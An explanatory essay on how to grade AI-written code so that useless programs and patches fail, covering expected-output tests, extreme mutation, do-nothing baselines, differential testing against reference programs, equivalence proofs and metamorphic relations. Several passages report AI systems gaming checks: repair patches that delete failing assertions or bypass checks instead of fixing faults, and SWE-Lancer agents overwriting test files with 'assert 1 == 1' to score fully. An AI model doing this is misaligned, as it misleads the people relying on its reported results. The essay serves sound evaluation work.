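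To test whether each program still worked, the organisers asked its author to write a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, along with code to decide whether each response was correct. Ruling out useless defences therefore required a checkable description of what every program should do.

Many of the programs were so small that any added defence would have looked like a huge increase in memory or running time, so the organisers padded them with an embedded PDF and a pointless calculation over it. Some teams noticed and deleted the padding, which gave them room to add the broad defences that the performance penalty was meant to discourage. The functional tests could not detect the deletion because no output depended on the deleted code.

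The final's change to the Security term had a larger effect. The organisers no longer launched their own attacks. A program scored 2 for security if no rival attacked it successfully and 1 otherwise, so leaving a vulnerable program in place no longer meant a score of 0. Replacing a program took it offline for one round, during which it earned no points. Rivals proved only 20 of the 82 sets of programs vulnerable, so many replacements only lost points.

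The blog post *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) uses DARPA's published data to calculate what a system would have scored in the final if it had never replaced a program or attacked anyone. It would have scored 258,500 points and come third, behind systems with 270,042 and 262,036. The actual score might have been lower, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against the originals.

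The imaginary system did nothing, so the programs it left in place still worked, unlike a useless program. Multiplying by availability made defences that broke a program worthless. But because the Security term counted only the attacks that rivals happened to find, the formula often rewarded a system for leaving real vulnerabilities alone. The qualifying round avoided this by testing both function and security against the organisers' own knowledge of each program.

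### What current models get wrong

Dai and Tessa's teams tested techniques on models that are now old, such as CodeLlama, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Since then, it has become more common to score security and function on the same outputs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, lists several benchmarks that do this, including SecRepoBench with 318 tasks in C and C++ and SusVibes with 186 in Python. The benchmark in *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) runs each program on experts' functional tests and attack inputs, and uses a language model to judge security where a fixed test can't.

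The broadest recent results come from Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*. They tested 32 models, the newest from August 2026, on 119 small tasks in five languages. Each model wrote 100 programs per task. They ran each program on an input designed to trigger the weakness in question, rather than scanning the code, and separately tested whether the program worked.

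Secure code that doesn't work is now a small problem on these tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs passed the functional tests 94% of the time, so at most 6% can have been secure but broken. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, the limit was 31%.

The opposite failure is much more common. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 28% of programs worked but failed the security test, and for GPT-5.6 Sol, 13% did. In a typical case, the program writes a user's message to a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. All of these programs pass functional tests, so those tests can't replace the security check.

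But Santos de Moura and colleagues used prompts that didn't ask for secure code, so nothing in the prompts pushed the models to sacrifice function for security. In some recent tests, asking for secure code still makes the results less functional. *RealSec-bench* (2026), which uses tasks from real code repositories, found that adding security guidelines to the prompt helped some models but made others write less functional code. Every model produced code that was both secure and working in fewer than 6% of first attempts.

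PromSec, which revised code until a scanner found nothing, had the highest share of removed code in Dai and colleagues' manual count. A developer who has an agent revise its code until the scan is clean creates much the same loop. They should rerun the functional tests after each revision, even if the model seldom writes broken code without that loop.

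## Adding tests with expected outputs

A functional test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an *expected output*, which somebody has decided is right for that input. A crash check also runs the program but ignores what it returns. Choosing an expected output requires knowing something about what the program is for, so a grader who adds tests loses some of the convenience of generic properties. A *pairing* is a check of behaviour that a grader adds to the generic checks so that useless programs fail, and the simplest pairing is a handful of tests.

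Here are three tests for `total_cents`:

```rust
#[test]
fn adds_amounts() {
    assert_eq!(total_cents(&["100", "250"]), Ok(350));
}

#[test]
fn rejects_bad_line() {
    assert!(total_cents(&["100", "abc"]).is_err());
}

#[test]
fn accepts_large_amount() {
    assert_eq!(total_cents(&["10000"]), Ok(10_000));
}
```

The four useless versions do as follows:

| Input | Expected | Constant | Error-swallowing | Over-rejecting | Early-return |
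|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100", "250" | `Ok(350)` | fails: `Ok(0)` | passes | passes | passes |
| "100", "abc" | `Err` | fails: `Ok(0)` | fails: `Ok(100)` | passes | passes |
| "10000" | `Ok(10000)` | fails: `Ok(0)` | passes | fails: `Err` | passes |

The test with an ordinary sum catches only the constant program. The test with a malformed line also catches the error-swallowing program, and the test with a 100-dollar payment also catches the over-rejecting one. The early-return program passes all three tests because none of their inputs has more than two lines.

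A test with 1,001 lines of "1" would catch the early-return program, but somebody has to think of that test. A coverage tool, which records which lines of code the tests run, would hint at the problem by showing that no test reaches `return Ok(0);`. Coverage can't replace expected outputs, though. If the three tests called the function and ignored the result, they would cover the same lines, and the constant program would pass.

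### Testing the input that crashed

An input that once crashed the program should have its own test. A test that expects `Err` for "100" and "abc" catches the error-swallowing program, which PatchBench would accept because it checks only for crashes on such inputs.

Developers of large projects often write such a test when they fix a crash. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used these tests to grade AI-written repairs. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, the Python interpreter and Chrome's JavaScript engine V8. They ran three repair systems, each with two models from 2025, and gave every combination five attempts at each vulnerability.

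Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests. Of these patches, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developers' new test.

| Repair system | Model | Passed the older checks | Of these, failed the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 (40.1%) |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 (41.7%) |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 (49.8%) |
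| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 (48.2%) |
| SWE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 (32.3%) |
| SWE-Agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 (42.0%) |

One of the vulnerabilities was in PHP's `range` function, which lists the values between a start and an end. Under PHP's specification, `range` should return a list of numbers if one argument is a number and the other is text. PHP has a code for each type: 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for an array. To detect a mixture, the function added the two arguments' codes and checked whether the sum was below 12, twice the code for text. In the call `range(9.9, '0')`, the codes came out as 5 and 7. These add up to 12, so the function treated both arguments as text and crashed when it tried to read 9.9 as a string.

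The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each code, which sends mixed arguments to the part of the function that handles numbers. The AI's patch kept the sum and, just before the point of the crash, added a check that raises an error unless both arguments are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. The developers' new test repeats the call and expects ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. With the AI's patch, PHP instead stops with an error saying that the first argument must be a valid string. Like the over-rejecting program, the patched function rejects an input it should accept.

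For some inputs, the right output is an error. Python's new test for a crash in `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` checks that the call raises a `TypeError`, and a test for HDF5, a data-storage library, checks that the function that used to crash returns its failure code. A patch that made either function return a normal-looking value would fail the test.

Yu and colleagues attributed 680 of the 1,250 failures to patches that violated the program's specification, as in the PHP case. Another 515 patches changed a different function from the one the developers fixed, which the researchers took as a sign of a wrong diagnosis. The remaining 55 had coding faults. One of these tried to detect an overflow in the LLVM compiler by adding two signed numbers and checking whether the sum had become smaller. C++ leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens and remove the check.

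The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209, some patches passed the older checks but none passed the new test, so more attempts with the same tools would probably not help much there. For 65 others, every patch that passed the older checks also passed the new test.

Some of the failing patches may be harmless. A test for libxml2, an XML library, compares the entire error message, so a patch that rejects the same bad file with a differently worded message fails. Newer models would probably do better than the two in this experiment, though agents from early 2026 still made many wrong repairs.

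The new test is also only one more input, and it lets some bad patches through. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that passed it and compared them with the developers' fixes:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 (74.4%) |
| Works, but its correctness is less obvious | 208 (12.2%) |
| Works, but costs more time or memory | 56 (3.3%) |
| Gets around a check instead of fixing the fault | 172 (10.1%) |

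Some patches in the last group deleted a failing assertion, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would hold. Others reserved far more memory than the program needed, so that a wrong index would still land inside the buffer. If the 172 patches in this group also count as wrong, 1,422 of the 2,952 patches (48%) were wrong even though they stopped the crash and passed the existing tests.

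### Finding out what the tests would miss

PHP's 18,700 tests didn't detect that `range` had started rejecting valid arguments. A grader can look for such gaps in advance with *mutation testing*, which puts small faults into a program, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and reruns the tests. A fault that no test detects usually indicates a gap. This can take a lot of computing time for large programs because there are so many places to put a fault.

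*Extreme mutation* makes a cruder change that suits the search for useless programs. It deletes the whole body of a function, fills in a fixed return value if the function needs one, and reruns the tests. If the tests run the function but none of them fails, the function is *pseudo-tested*. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, illustrate this with a Java class much like the following, and a test for it:

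```java
class Calculation {
    int value = 0;
    void add(int x) { value += x; }
    boolean isEven() { return value % 2 == 0; }
}

// the test
Calculation calc = new Calculation();
calc.add(6);
assertTrue(calc.isEven());
```

The test runs every line of the class. But if `add` has an empty body, `value` stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

Extreme mutation would replace the body of `total_cents` with `Ok(0)`, which gives the constant program, and then with another fixed value such as `Ok(1)`. Niedermayr and colleagues try two values because a test may happen to expect one of them, and they count a function as tested if either version fails. That is too lenient for a grader, which should require both versions to fail. If the only test of `total_cents` checks that an empty list gives `Ok(0)`, the `Ok(1)` version fails and the function counts as tested, yet the constant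 program passes.

In 14 open-source Java projects, Niedermayr and colleagues found that on average 11.4% of the functions run by unit tests, which check small pieces of code, were pseudo-tested. For system tests, which run the whole program and check only the end result, the figure was 35.5%. This is a problem for graders of AI-written programs, who may find it easiest to run the whole program and check its output.

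Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the measurement on 21 Java projects with a different tool (*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, 2018). Of 28,808 functions, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the rate ranged from 1% to 46% between projects.

The reasons were often simple. In Apache Commons IO, a test wrote data to an object that copies everything to two outputs, then checked that the outputs were equal. With the writing function emptied, both outputs were empty, so the test still passed. In Apache Commons Codec, a test called a comparison function on a list of word pairs but never checked the results. When the researchers added that check, they found that one of the pairs was wrong.

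SCIFIO, a library for scientific images, had the highest rate of pseudo-tested functions. Of its 72, 62 insert metadata into medical images, and the tests never check that the metadata is there. An agent could delete this code to stop a crash, much as one deleted nDPI's code for extracting connection details, and the tests would still pass.

Many pseudo-tested functions don't matter much, however. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of them with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth more testing.

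Deleting whole functions also misses smaller gaps. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, deleted single statements in 27 Java projects and found 722 whose absence no test noticed. Of these, 350 (48%) were in functions that extreme mutation counts as tested. (When they examined a sample of 119 by hand, they set aside 27 as logging code or errors of their tool, so the true numbers are somewhat lower.)

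In one of their examples, a test gives invalid data to a decoder and checks that the resulting exception has the right type. The check is inside a `catch` block, so it runs only if the decoder throws an exception. If someone deletes the decoder's `throw` statement, the check never runs and the test passes, even though the decoder now fails silently by returning a normal-looking result for corrupt data. One extra line that fails the test when no exception is thrown would catch this.

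Early repair tools exploited such gaps, though no one designed them to. GenProg's accepted patches mostly deleted functionality, and Qi and colleagues found the same for two related systems, RSRepair and AE. Across the three systems, 181 patches gave the right outputs on all tests, and 163 of those amounted to a single deletion.

Kali, their deletion-only tool, shows how weak those tests were. It could delete a line or block, make an `if` always take the same branch, or insert an early `return`. These edits passed all the tests for 27 of the 105 defects, against 18 for GenProg. For 24 of those 27, the edits removed functionality without properly repairing the program. Qi and colleagues point out that a test suite can be good enough for human developers but too weak for an automatic tool, which has less context.

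### Tests written by AI models

Models now write many tests themselves. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Prompting each model in four ways produced 14,320 sets of tests, of which 72.1% were usable. The researchers then changed the functions and counted how often the usable tests detected the changes.

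| Change to the function | Noticed | Code that the tests never reached |
|---|---|---|
| Different return value | 84.2% | left out |
| Different type of exception | 62.5% | left out |
| `throw` statement deleted | 47.5% | counts as missed |
| Body of a `catch` block emptied | 10.0% | counts as missed |

Tests like these would probably expose the constant program, which returns a wrong value for nearly every input. They would be much worse at exposing swallowed errors, because an empty `catch` block is Java's equivalent of `except: pass`. Part of the difference between 84.2% and 10.0% exists because only the lower figure includes code that the tests never reached. This hardly matters for grading, because a test that never triggers an error can't show whether the program hides it.

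The models also tended to use ordinary inputs. They used a negative number for only 23.8% of numeric parameters, and an empty string or list in only 38.8% of the cases where one was possible. The true shares may be higher, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments.

Tests, like programs, can be useless. One of the four prompting methods relied on a tool called Panta, which in 1,073 cases produced a placeholder whose only check was `assertTrue(true)`, which passes whatever the program does. Another 623 sets of tests failed because they expected an output that the original function doesn't give.

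Such tests can have high coverage and still miss most faults. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that AI-written tests for one small function ran every line and branch but detected only 4% of the faults planted in it.

Models can also help find gaps in the tests. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gives a model the task, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asks for a faulty program that still passes. For the three tests of `total_cents`, the early-return program would be a good answer, and it would show the tester the need for a longer list. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) sets two agents against each other, with one writing tests and the other writing faulty versions for them to catch.

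### Grading an empty answer first

A grader can also test the finished grade on an answer that does nothing. This *do-nothing baseline* takes one run, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can reveal.

Their clearest example comes from customer service rather than programming. In the airline part of the τ-bench benchmark, an agent handles customers' requests by changing a database. In 38% of the tasks, the request is deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

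Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the score of such a trivial agent. At least seven of the ten benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench Verified, did not.

Tests with expected outputs can still pass a useless program. ReLU, a function common in neural networks, returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As Zhu and colleagues note, testing it on random negative inputs can't distinguish a correct program from one that always returns 0. Running the tests on a program that always returns 0 first would expose this problem.

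But trying an empty answer reveals only the crudest gaps in the tests. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, tested programs on random values but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the share of programs counted as correct by 31 percentage points. The programs wrongly counted as correct did real work and, like the early-return program, failed only on inputs that the benchmark never tried.

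Some recent benchmarks therefore also test their graders on nearly correct answers. *Back to Basics* (2026), which tests agents that use websites, checks its graders on empty attempts and on attempts that stop just before the last required step. Both graders rejected every empty attempt.

In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents have to make existing programs faster, so skipping part of the computation is an obvious shortcut. Its makers wrote eight deliberately invalid programs, and the benchmark's checks rejected all eight. Four of them passed the tests of a single component and failed only when the checks ran the whole application. System tests leave more functions pseudo-tested, but they can catch faults that component tests miss, so a careful grader uses both.

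### What tests cost and who should write them

For `total_cents`, writing the three tests takes a few minutes and running them takes almost no time. Checking the tests with extreme mutation requires at most two versions of each function and takes a few hours for a medium-sized project, according to Niedermayr and colleagues.

The harder part is knowing the right answers. The expected outputs in PVBench were easy to get because the developers had already fixed the crashes. For programs that print their results, they could run the fixed version on the crashing input and save the output, and projects such as PHP and LLVM have scripts for this. But this works only when a correct version exists, so it is better suited to grading repair tools than to repairing a crash that nobody has fixed yet.

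If the same model writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. Suppose a model takes the request for `total_cents` to mean that malformed lines count as 0. It writes the error-swallowing program and a test that expects `Ok(100)` for "100" and "abc", which the program passes.

A model that writes tests from finished code may also copy the code's faults into the expected outputs. For example, a model that reads the early-return program could easily add a test that expects `Ok(0)` for 1,001 lines. Shi and colleagues gave their models the source code and treated the original function as correct, so their results don't show how often models copy faults this way.

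It is safer to write the tests from the request, before the program exists. For agent tasks, *Veritas* (2026) writes a grader from the task description and the starting files, without access to a reference solution, official tests or anyone's attempt. The grader then can't inherit a fault from the code, but it can still be based on a misreading of the task. A model is unlikely to notice such a misreading by itself. In *VerifierBench* (2026), for example, an agent can test its grader only on sample solutions it wrote itself, which may contain the same mistake.

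The model that writes the program shouldn't be able to change the tests. Zhu and colleagues found that agents in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, could overwrite the test files with a check such as `assert 1 == 1` and score 100% without doing any of the work. Letting the model read the tests is also risky, because it can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. *Accelerate Bench* lets agents practise on public inputs but scores them with private checks, most of which include inputs the agents haven't seen.

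The person who asked for the program should read the tests' expected outputs, no matter who writes the tests. This is far less work than reviewing the code, and they don't need to know Rust to say whether a list containing "abc" should produce a total or an error.

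## Comparing outputs with a reference program

Somebody has to decide the expected output for every hand-written test, which limits how many tests a grader can have. If a trusted program for the same task exists, it can supply the expected outputs, and the grader can check as many inputs as computing time allows. *Differential testing* means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing what they do. When one is a reference program, any difference is treated as an error in the other.

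### How the comparison works

A differential test of `total_cents` needs a generator, which makes up lists of lines, and a loop:

```rust
for _ in 0..300 {
    let lines = random_lines();
    assert_eq!(total_cents(&lines).ok(), reference(&lines).ok());
}
```

Both functions process the same list, and `assert_eq!` panics if their results differ. `.ok()` discards any error message, because two correct programs may describe the same malformed line in different words. The result still shows whether an error occurred, so the loop can catch a program that fails to report errors.

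Many programs also produce output that changes from run to run, such as the current time or a random identifier. A direct comparison would report a difference even between two runs of the same program. Testers usually run the reference program several times on each input and ignore the parts of the output that change, but the test then no longer checks those parts. PatchBench's output check is stricter and drops the whole input if the output changes.

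### How many inputs are enough

Suppose the two programs differ on a share p of the lists that the generator makes. One random list misses the difference with probability 1 − p, and n independent lists all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. So:

```
chance of finding the difference = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a program's output differs from the reference program's on 1% of lists, testing 300 random lists has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding a difference. If the outputs differ on a fraction p of lists, it takes about 3/p lists to reach 95%, so a difference on one list in 10,000 needs about 30,000. Testing that many is still quick for a function like `total_cents`.

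The value of p depends on the generator. If it makes lists of up to 100 lines, the early-return program always agrees with the reference, because it goes wrong only above 1,000 lines. Then p = 0, and the formula gives 1 − 1^n = 0 however many lists are tested. If the generator picks lengths evenly from 0 to 2,000, about half the lists are long enough, and testing ten lists will expose the fault with a probability of 99.9%.

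Whether the comparison catches the other useless versions also depends on the generator. A generator that makes only valid amounts never exposes the error-swallowing program. If it makes random text instead, nearly every list contains a malformed line, so the reference and the over-rejecting program both return an error.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) describes a Rust version of the Zopfli compressor produced by Syzygy, a system that translates C into Rust. The Rust version passed tests on a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long, so these tests never included an empty input. When the input is empty, the C program writes a final block, but the Rust version writes nothing.

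Random sampling is a poor way to find such cases, so Hassnain chose integer inputs at the ends of their range and next to powers of two. The same rule applied to the length of a list would include the empty list and a list of 1,025 lines. The longer list would expose the early-return program.

### AutoPatchBench

Meta used differential testing to grade AI-written crash repairs in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark released in April 2025. The benchmark has 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers found in C and C++ projects, each with the developers' own fix as the reference. The published results cover an easier subset of 113 in which the cause of the crash is in a single function.

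Meta's repair tool gave a model the crash report and the source code of the functions named in the report, and asked it to rewrite one of those functions. The tool then compiled the program and ran the input that had caused the crash. If either step failed, the model received the error message and tried again.

Patches that stopped the crash went through ten minutes of fuzzing and then a comparison with the developers' version, based on the values the program holds in memory while it runs. Since the model and the developers may have changed different functions, a script first looked for the nearest function that leads to both changes. It then used a debugger to record the arguments, local variables and return value of that function's caller. For example, if `load` calls `parse`, and `parse` calls both of the changed functions, the script compares the values in `load`.

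The script ran each input three times and ignored any values that varied. It also ignored fields with "build" or "time" in their names, because build identifiers stay constant within one program but differ between two versions of it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's patches stopped the crash in 61.1% of cases (about 69), but only 5.3% (about 6) also passed both the fuzzing and the comparison. The other models had similar results, with around 60% passing the crash check and 5% to 11% passing all the checks. These figures are weak evidence of how current agents perform, because all of these models have since been replaced and the tool could edit only functions in the crash report, so it couldn't fix faults elsewhere.

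The more lasting result concerns the checks. Security experts read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the ten minutes of fuzzing:

| Experts' verdict | Comparison accepted | Comparison rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 |

Of the 44 patches, 39 were wrong even though fuzzing had found no crashes in them. The comparison rejected 32 of these, which would have saved the experts most of their work. But a patch that passed the comparison was still more likely to be wrong than right.

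It is less clear how often the comparison rejects correct patches. It accepted all five of them, but a method that rejects 30% of correct patches would still have about a 17% chance of accepting all five.

### Internal state or final output

Many fuzz tests discard the library's output, but Meta didn't have to adapt them because a debugger can read the state of any program. Comparing internal state can also reveal a wrong value that the program has stored but not yet used.

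The drawback is that two correct programs may hold different values. Suppose two repairs of the same overflow both result in the correct file, but one reserves a 1,024-byte buffer and the other a 2,048-byte buffer. If the program stores the buffer's size in a variable, the states differ, and the grader rejects a good repair.

State comparison can also accept bad repairs in two cases that Meta reports. The script counted the two versions as equivalent if the analysis timed out on both. For some vulnerabilities, there was nothing to compare because the crashing input never reached the point in the developers' version where the debugger was supposed to stop.

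Comparing final outputs avoids most of the false alarms, because internal differences such as buffer size don't matter to users. But it misses faults that don't affect the output during the test. Its accuracy also depends on what the grader counts as output, and several of the systems that Hassnain re-tested counted too little.

SACTOR, another C-to-Rust system, translated a program that calculates poker odds. The translation contained a stub that returned "true" for every card, which made it nearly the constant program. The project's own test printed a failure message but exited with code 0, and SACTOR accepted the translation because it checked only the exit code. Comparing the printed text would have caught the stub.

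In another case, a translated version of the compressor bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every compressed file. The normal decompression command rejects such files, but the check missed the error because it ran each file through a recovery tool first.

### When a difference is not an error

A grader who treats every difference from the reference as a failure assumes that the reference shows the only acceptable behaviour. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) tests this assumption on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in Python projects. An AI tool writes a patch from the description of a problem, and the benchmark runs some of the project's tests on the patch. The developers' own fix is available as a reference.

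Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which searches for differences in behavior between two patches instead of sampling at random. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times per patch and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

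On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff exposed differences in 56. CoverUp, a general-purpose tool that also uses a language model to write tests, exposed none, partly because it could produce tests for only 40 of the patches.

Across three AI tools, 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark behaved differently from the developers' fix. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
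|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Certainly right | 4 (5.2%) |
| Undecided | 51 (66.2%) |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with a certain setting it also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check, but the AI's patch skipped it whenever that setting was on. Ordinary points worked again, but SymPy also silently accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

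In one undecided case, saving certain figures in matplotlib, a plotting library, raised an error because one part of them, the canvas, can't be saved. The AI's patch removes the canvas when saving, so a reloaded figure has none. With the developers' fix, the canvas is available after reloading. The only requirement in the problem description was that the error go away, so both behaviours are consistent with it.

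Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. Rejecting every patch that behaved differently from the reference would have removed nearly three times as many. That would be reasonable if each rejected patch went to a human reviewer, along with a test that shows the difference. But it would be a poor way to rank AI tools, because a tool could lose points for decisions that nobody had specified.

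### Where reference programs come from

An older version of the same program is often the easiest reference to get. If a developer asks an agent to make a program faster or tidier, the new version should give the same outputs as the old one. If the agent is fixing a bug, the old version works as a reference only on inputs it handled correctly. For example, a grader who trusted the first draft of `total_cents` on a sum too large for 64 bits would mark the correct version wrong.

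If no older version exists, the grader can compare the program's outputs with those of an independent implementation. Several mature ones are available for some tasks, such as decompressing a standard file format. But Hughes points out in *How to Specify it!* that writing a second program just for the comparison takes a lot of work, and that the second program is likely to contain the same mistakes. Two AI models given the same vague request might also misread it in the same way, and their programs would then agree on every input. If the programs disagree, the grader knows that at least one is wrong or the request was unclear, but can't tell which of these is the case.

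In translation, the original program is the reference, because the new program is supposed to do the same thing. Translating C into Rust is a good test of whether generic properties such as memory safety are enough. The main reason to translate is that safe Rust rules out memory errors, but a translation that loses half the program's features is just as memory-safe as a faithful one.

Hassnain re-tested the published translations from eleven systems that use language models and found faulty ones from all eleven. Of the 160 defects found, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. One translated function was supposed to append the first n characters of a text to a buffer, but it ignored n and appended the whole text.

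The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the check never compared the two programs on an input where they differ. In three of the other five, it compared only part of the output, as with the poker program. The problem was usually the choice of inputs, not the method of comparing outputs.

Hassnain's tests also missed bugs. To measure how many, Hassnain planted small bugs in working translations. The tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system, so the true number of defects is probably higher than 160.

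The reference program can also be wrong. In one library, the Rust version was correct where the C original had a bug, but Hassnain counted the difference as a defect because the task was to reproduce the C. Hassnain ignored differences on inputs for which C leaves the result undefined, and used sanitizers, two compilers and three levels of optimisation to identify those inputs.

Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, take the opposite view, that the right answer is whatever the compiled C program does on the test machine, even if the C standard leaves that behaviour undefined. In practice, however, their automatic scoring skips test cases known to depend on undefined behaviour.

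The benchmark, designed for a DARPA programme on translating C into Rust, measures both the behaviour and the safety of every translation. The behaviour score compares printed output, error output, exit codes and changes to files. For libraries, it also compares the state that a call leaves behind. Translators get some of the test programs six months in advance, while others stay hidden until the evaluation.

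The safety score counts the operations that Rust allows only in code marked `unsafe`, such as following a raw memory address. A translation that does nothing would contain none of these operations, so it would look perfectly safe but fail the behaviour tests. A copy of the C program written entirely in `unsafe` Rust could pass those tests but would score poorly on safety.

The safety count still needs interpretation. Libraries need some `unsafe` code so that C programs can call them. One team wrote a safe function and an `unsafe` wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper repeated all of the function's work, so the safe version never ran. *CRUST-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark, instead gives the translator a safe Rust interface to fill in and runs tests against it, which leaves less room for such wrappers.

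### Proving equivalence instead of sampling

A proof that two programs behave alike covers every input in the model, so it doesn't depend on a generator to choose test inputs. In lf-lean, a project that translated programs from Rocq to Lean, Theorem applied this idea to all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming.

For each statement, the tool uses the Rocq source to derive a theorem that the Lean translation is equivalent to the original. An AI agent writes the translation, and another program converts it back into Rocq so that both sides of the theorem are in the same language. The agent then proves the theorem.

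AI agents completed 1,237 statements (97%) on their own. Six very hard statements blocked the remaining 39. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest.

The natural definition of "equivalent" for types of data is that one can convert values from one type to the other and back without losing anything. Applied to logical statements, this definition makes all true statements equivalent, so "True" would be a valid translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct. This is the same problem as the constant program, but with a statement instead of a program. Theorem avoids it by requiring the parts of the two statements to correspond, as well as the whole.

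Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) apply this approach to C and Rust in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Their tool, R2C2, compiles both programs to the same intermediate language. An AI agent then tries to prove that every possible behavior of the Rust program is also possible in the C program. The tool proved 486 of 519 translations correct, averaging $3.05 and 24 minutes each.

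For 26 others, R2C2 produced an input on which the two programs differ. Only three of these differences were real errors. The other 23 depended on undefined behaviour in C that had become well defined in the intermediate language.

Sampling would miss one of the real errors, because no ordinary generator makes texts of more than four billion characters. The C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number, so it treats a text of 4,294,967,299 characters as having a length of 3 and processes only three characters. The Rust version goes on to the fourth and panics.

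The programs were short, averaging 13 lines. For a 312-line image library, the proofs for the reading and writing functions took 12.6 and 7.0 hours. For now, differential testing will therefore still take less time than proofs for most large programs.

A formal check can also pass without comparing the two programs. VERT, one of the systems in Hassnain's re-test, used a model checker, a tool that examines every case up to some limit. It had recorded 90 passes, but in all 90 the check never reached the line that compares the programs.

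### Relations between runs

A new program usually has no reference, but a grader may still know how its results on different inputs should relate to each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the technique of the same name, which checks these relations without needing to know the right answer for any single input.

One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a route is the shortest. But if the program's route from x to y passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the distance it gave for the whole route. Running the program on the two parts can therefore reveal an error.

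`total_cents` has a similar relation. Joining two lists should add their totals:

```
total(a followed by b) = total(a) + total(b)
```

The program must return an error for the joined list if it returns one for either part or if the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits. If a and b each contain 600 lines of "1", the early-return program returns 600 for each part. The joined list has 1,200 lines, so the program returns 0 for it instead of 1,200. The relation exposes the fault without anyone having to work out a total by hand.

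The result still depends on the input generator. If it produces parts of up to 100 lines, the joined list has at most 200 lines, and the early-return program passes every time.

The constant program satisfies the relation for all lists, because 0 = 0 + 0. So does the error-swallowing program, which counts a malformed line as 0 both in the part and in the joined list. The over-rejecting program passes as well, since a line that is too long causes an error in both places. All three are wrong in a consistent way, which a relation between runs can't detect. A few tests with known answers can:

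| Check | Constant | Error-swallowing | Over-rejecting | Early-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, 600 + 600 lines of "1" | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| "250" gives `Ok(250)` | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| "abc" gives `Err` | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| "10000" gives `Ok(10000)` | fails | passes | fails | passes |

These tests need only one line each. Any list can be cut into single lines, so if the relation holds for every pair of lists, the results on single lines determine the result on every longer list. A program that satisfies the relation and handles every single line correctly is therefore correct on all non-empty lists. Testing can only sample both conditions, but checking the relation tests the program on long lists, and the concrete tests check whether it interprets individual lines correctly. Chen and colleagues also intended their method to be used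 alongside other ways of choosing tests.

Some fuzz tests already contain such relations. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows one from C-Blosc2, a compression library. The test computes a checksum of the data piece by piece, then all at once, and stops with an error if the results differ. This is almost the same relation as for `total_cents`.

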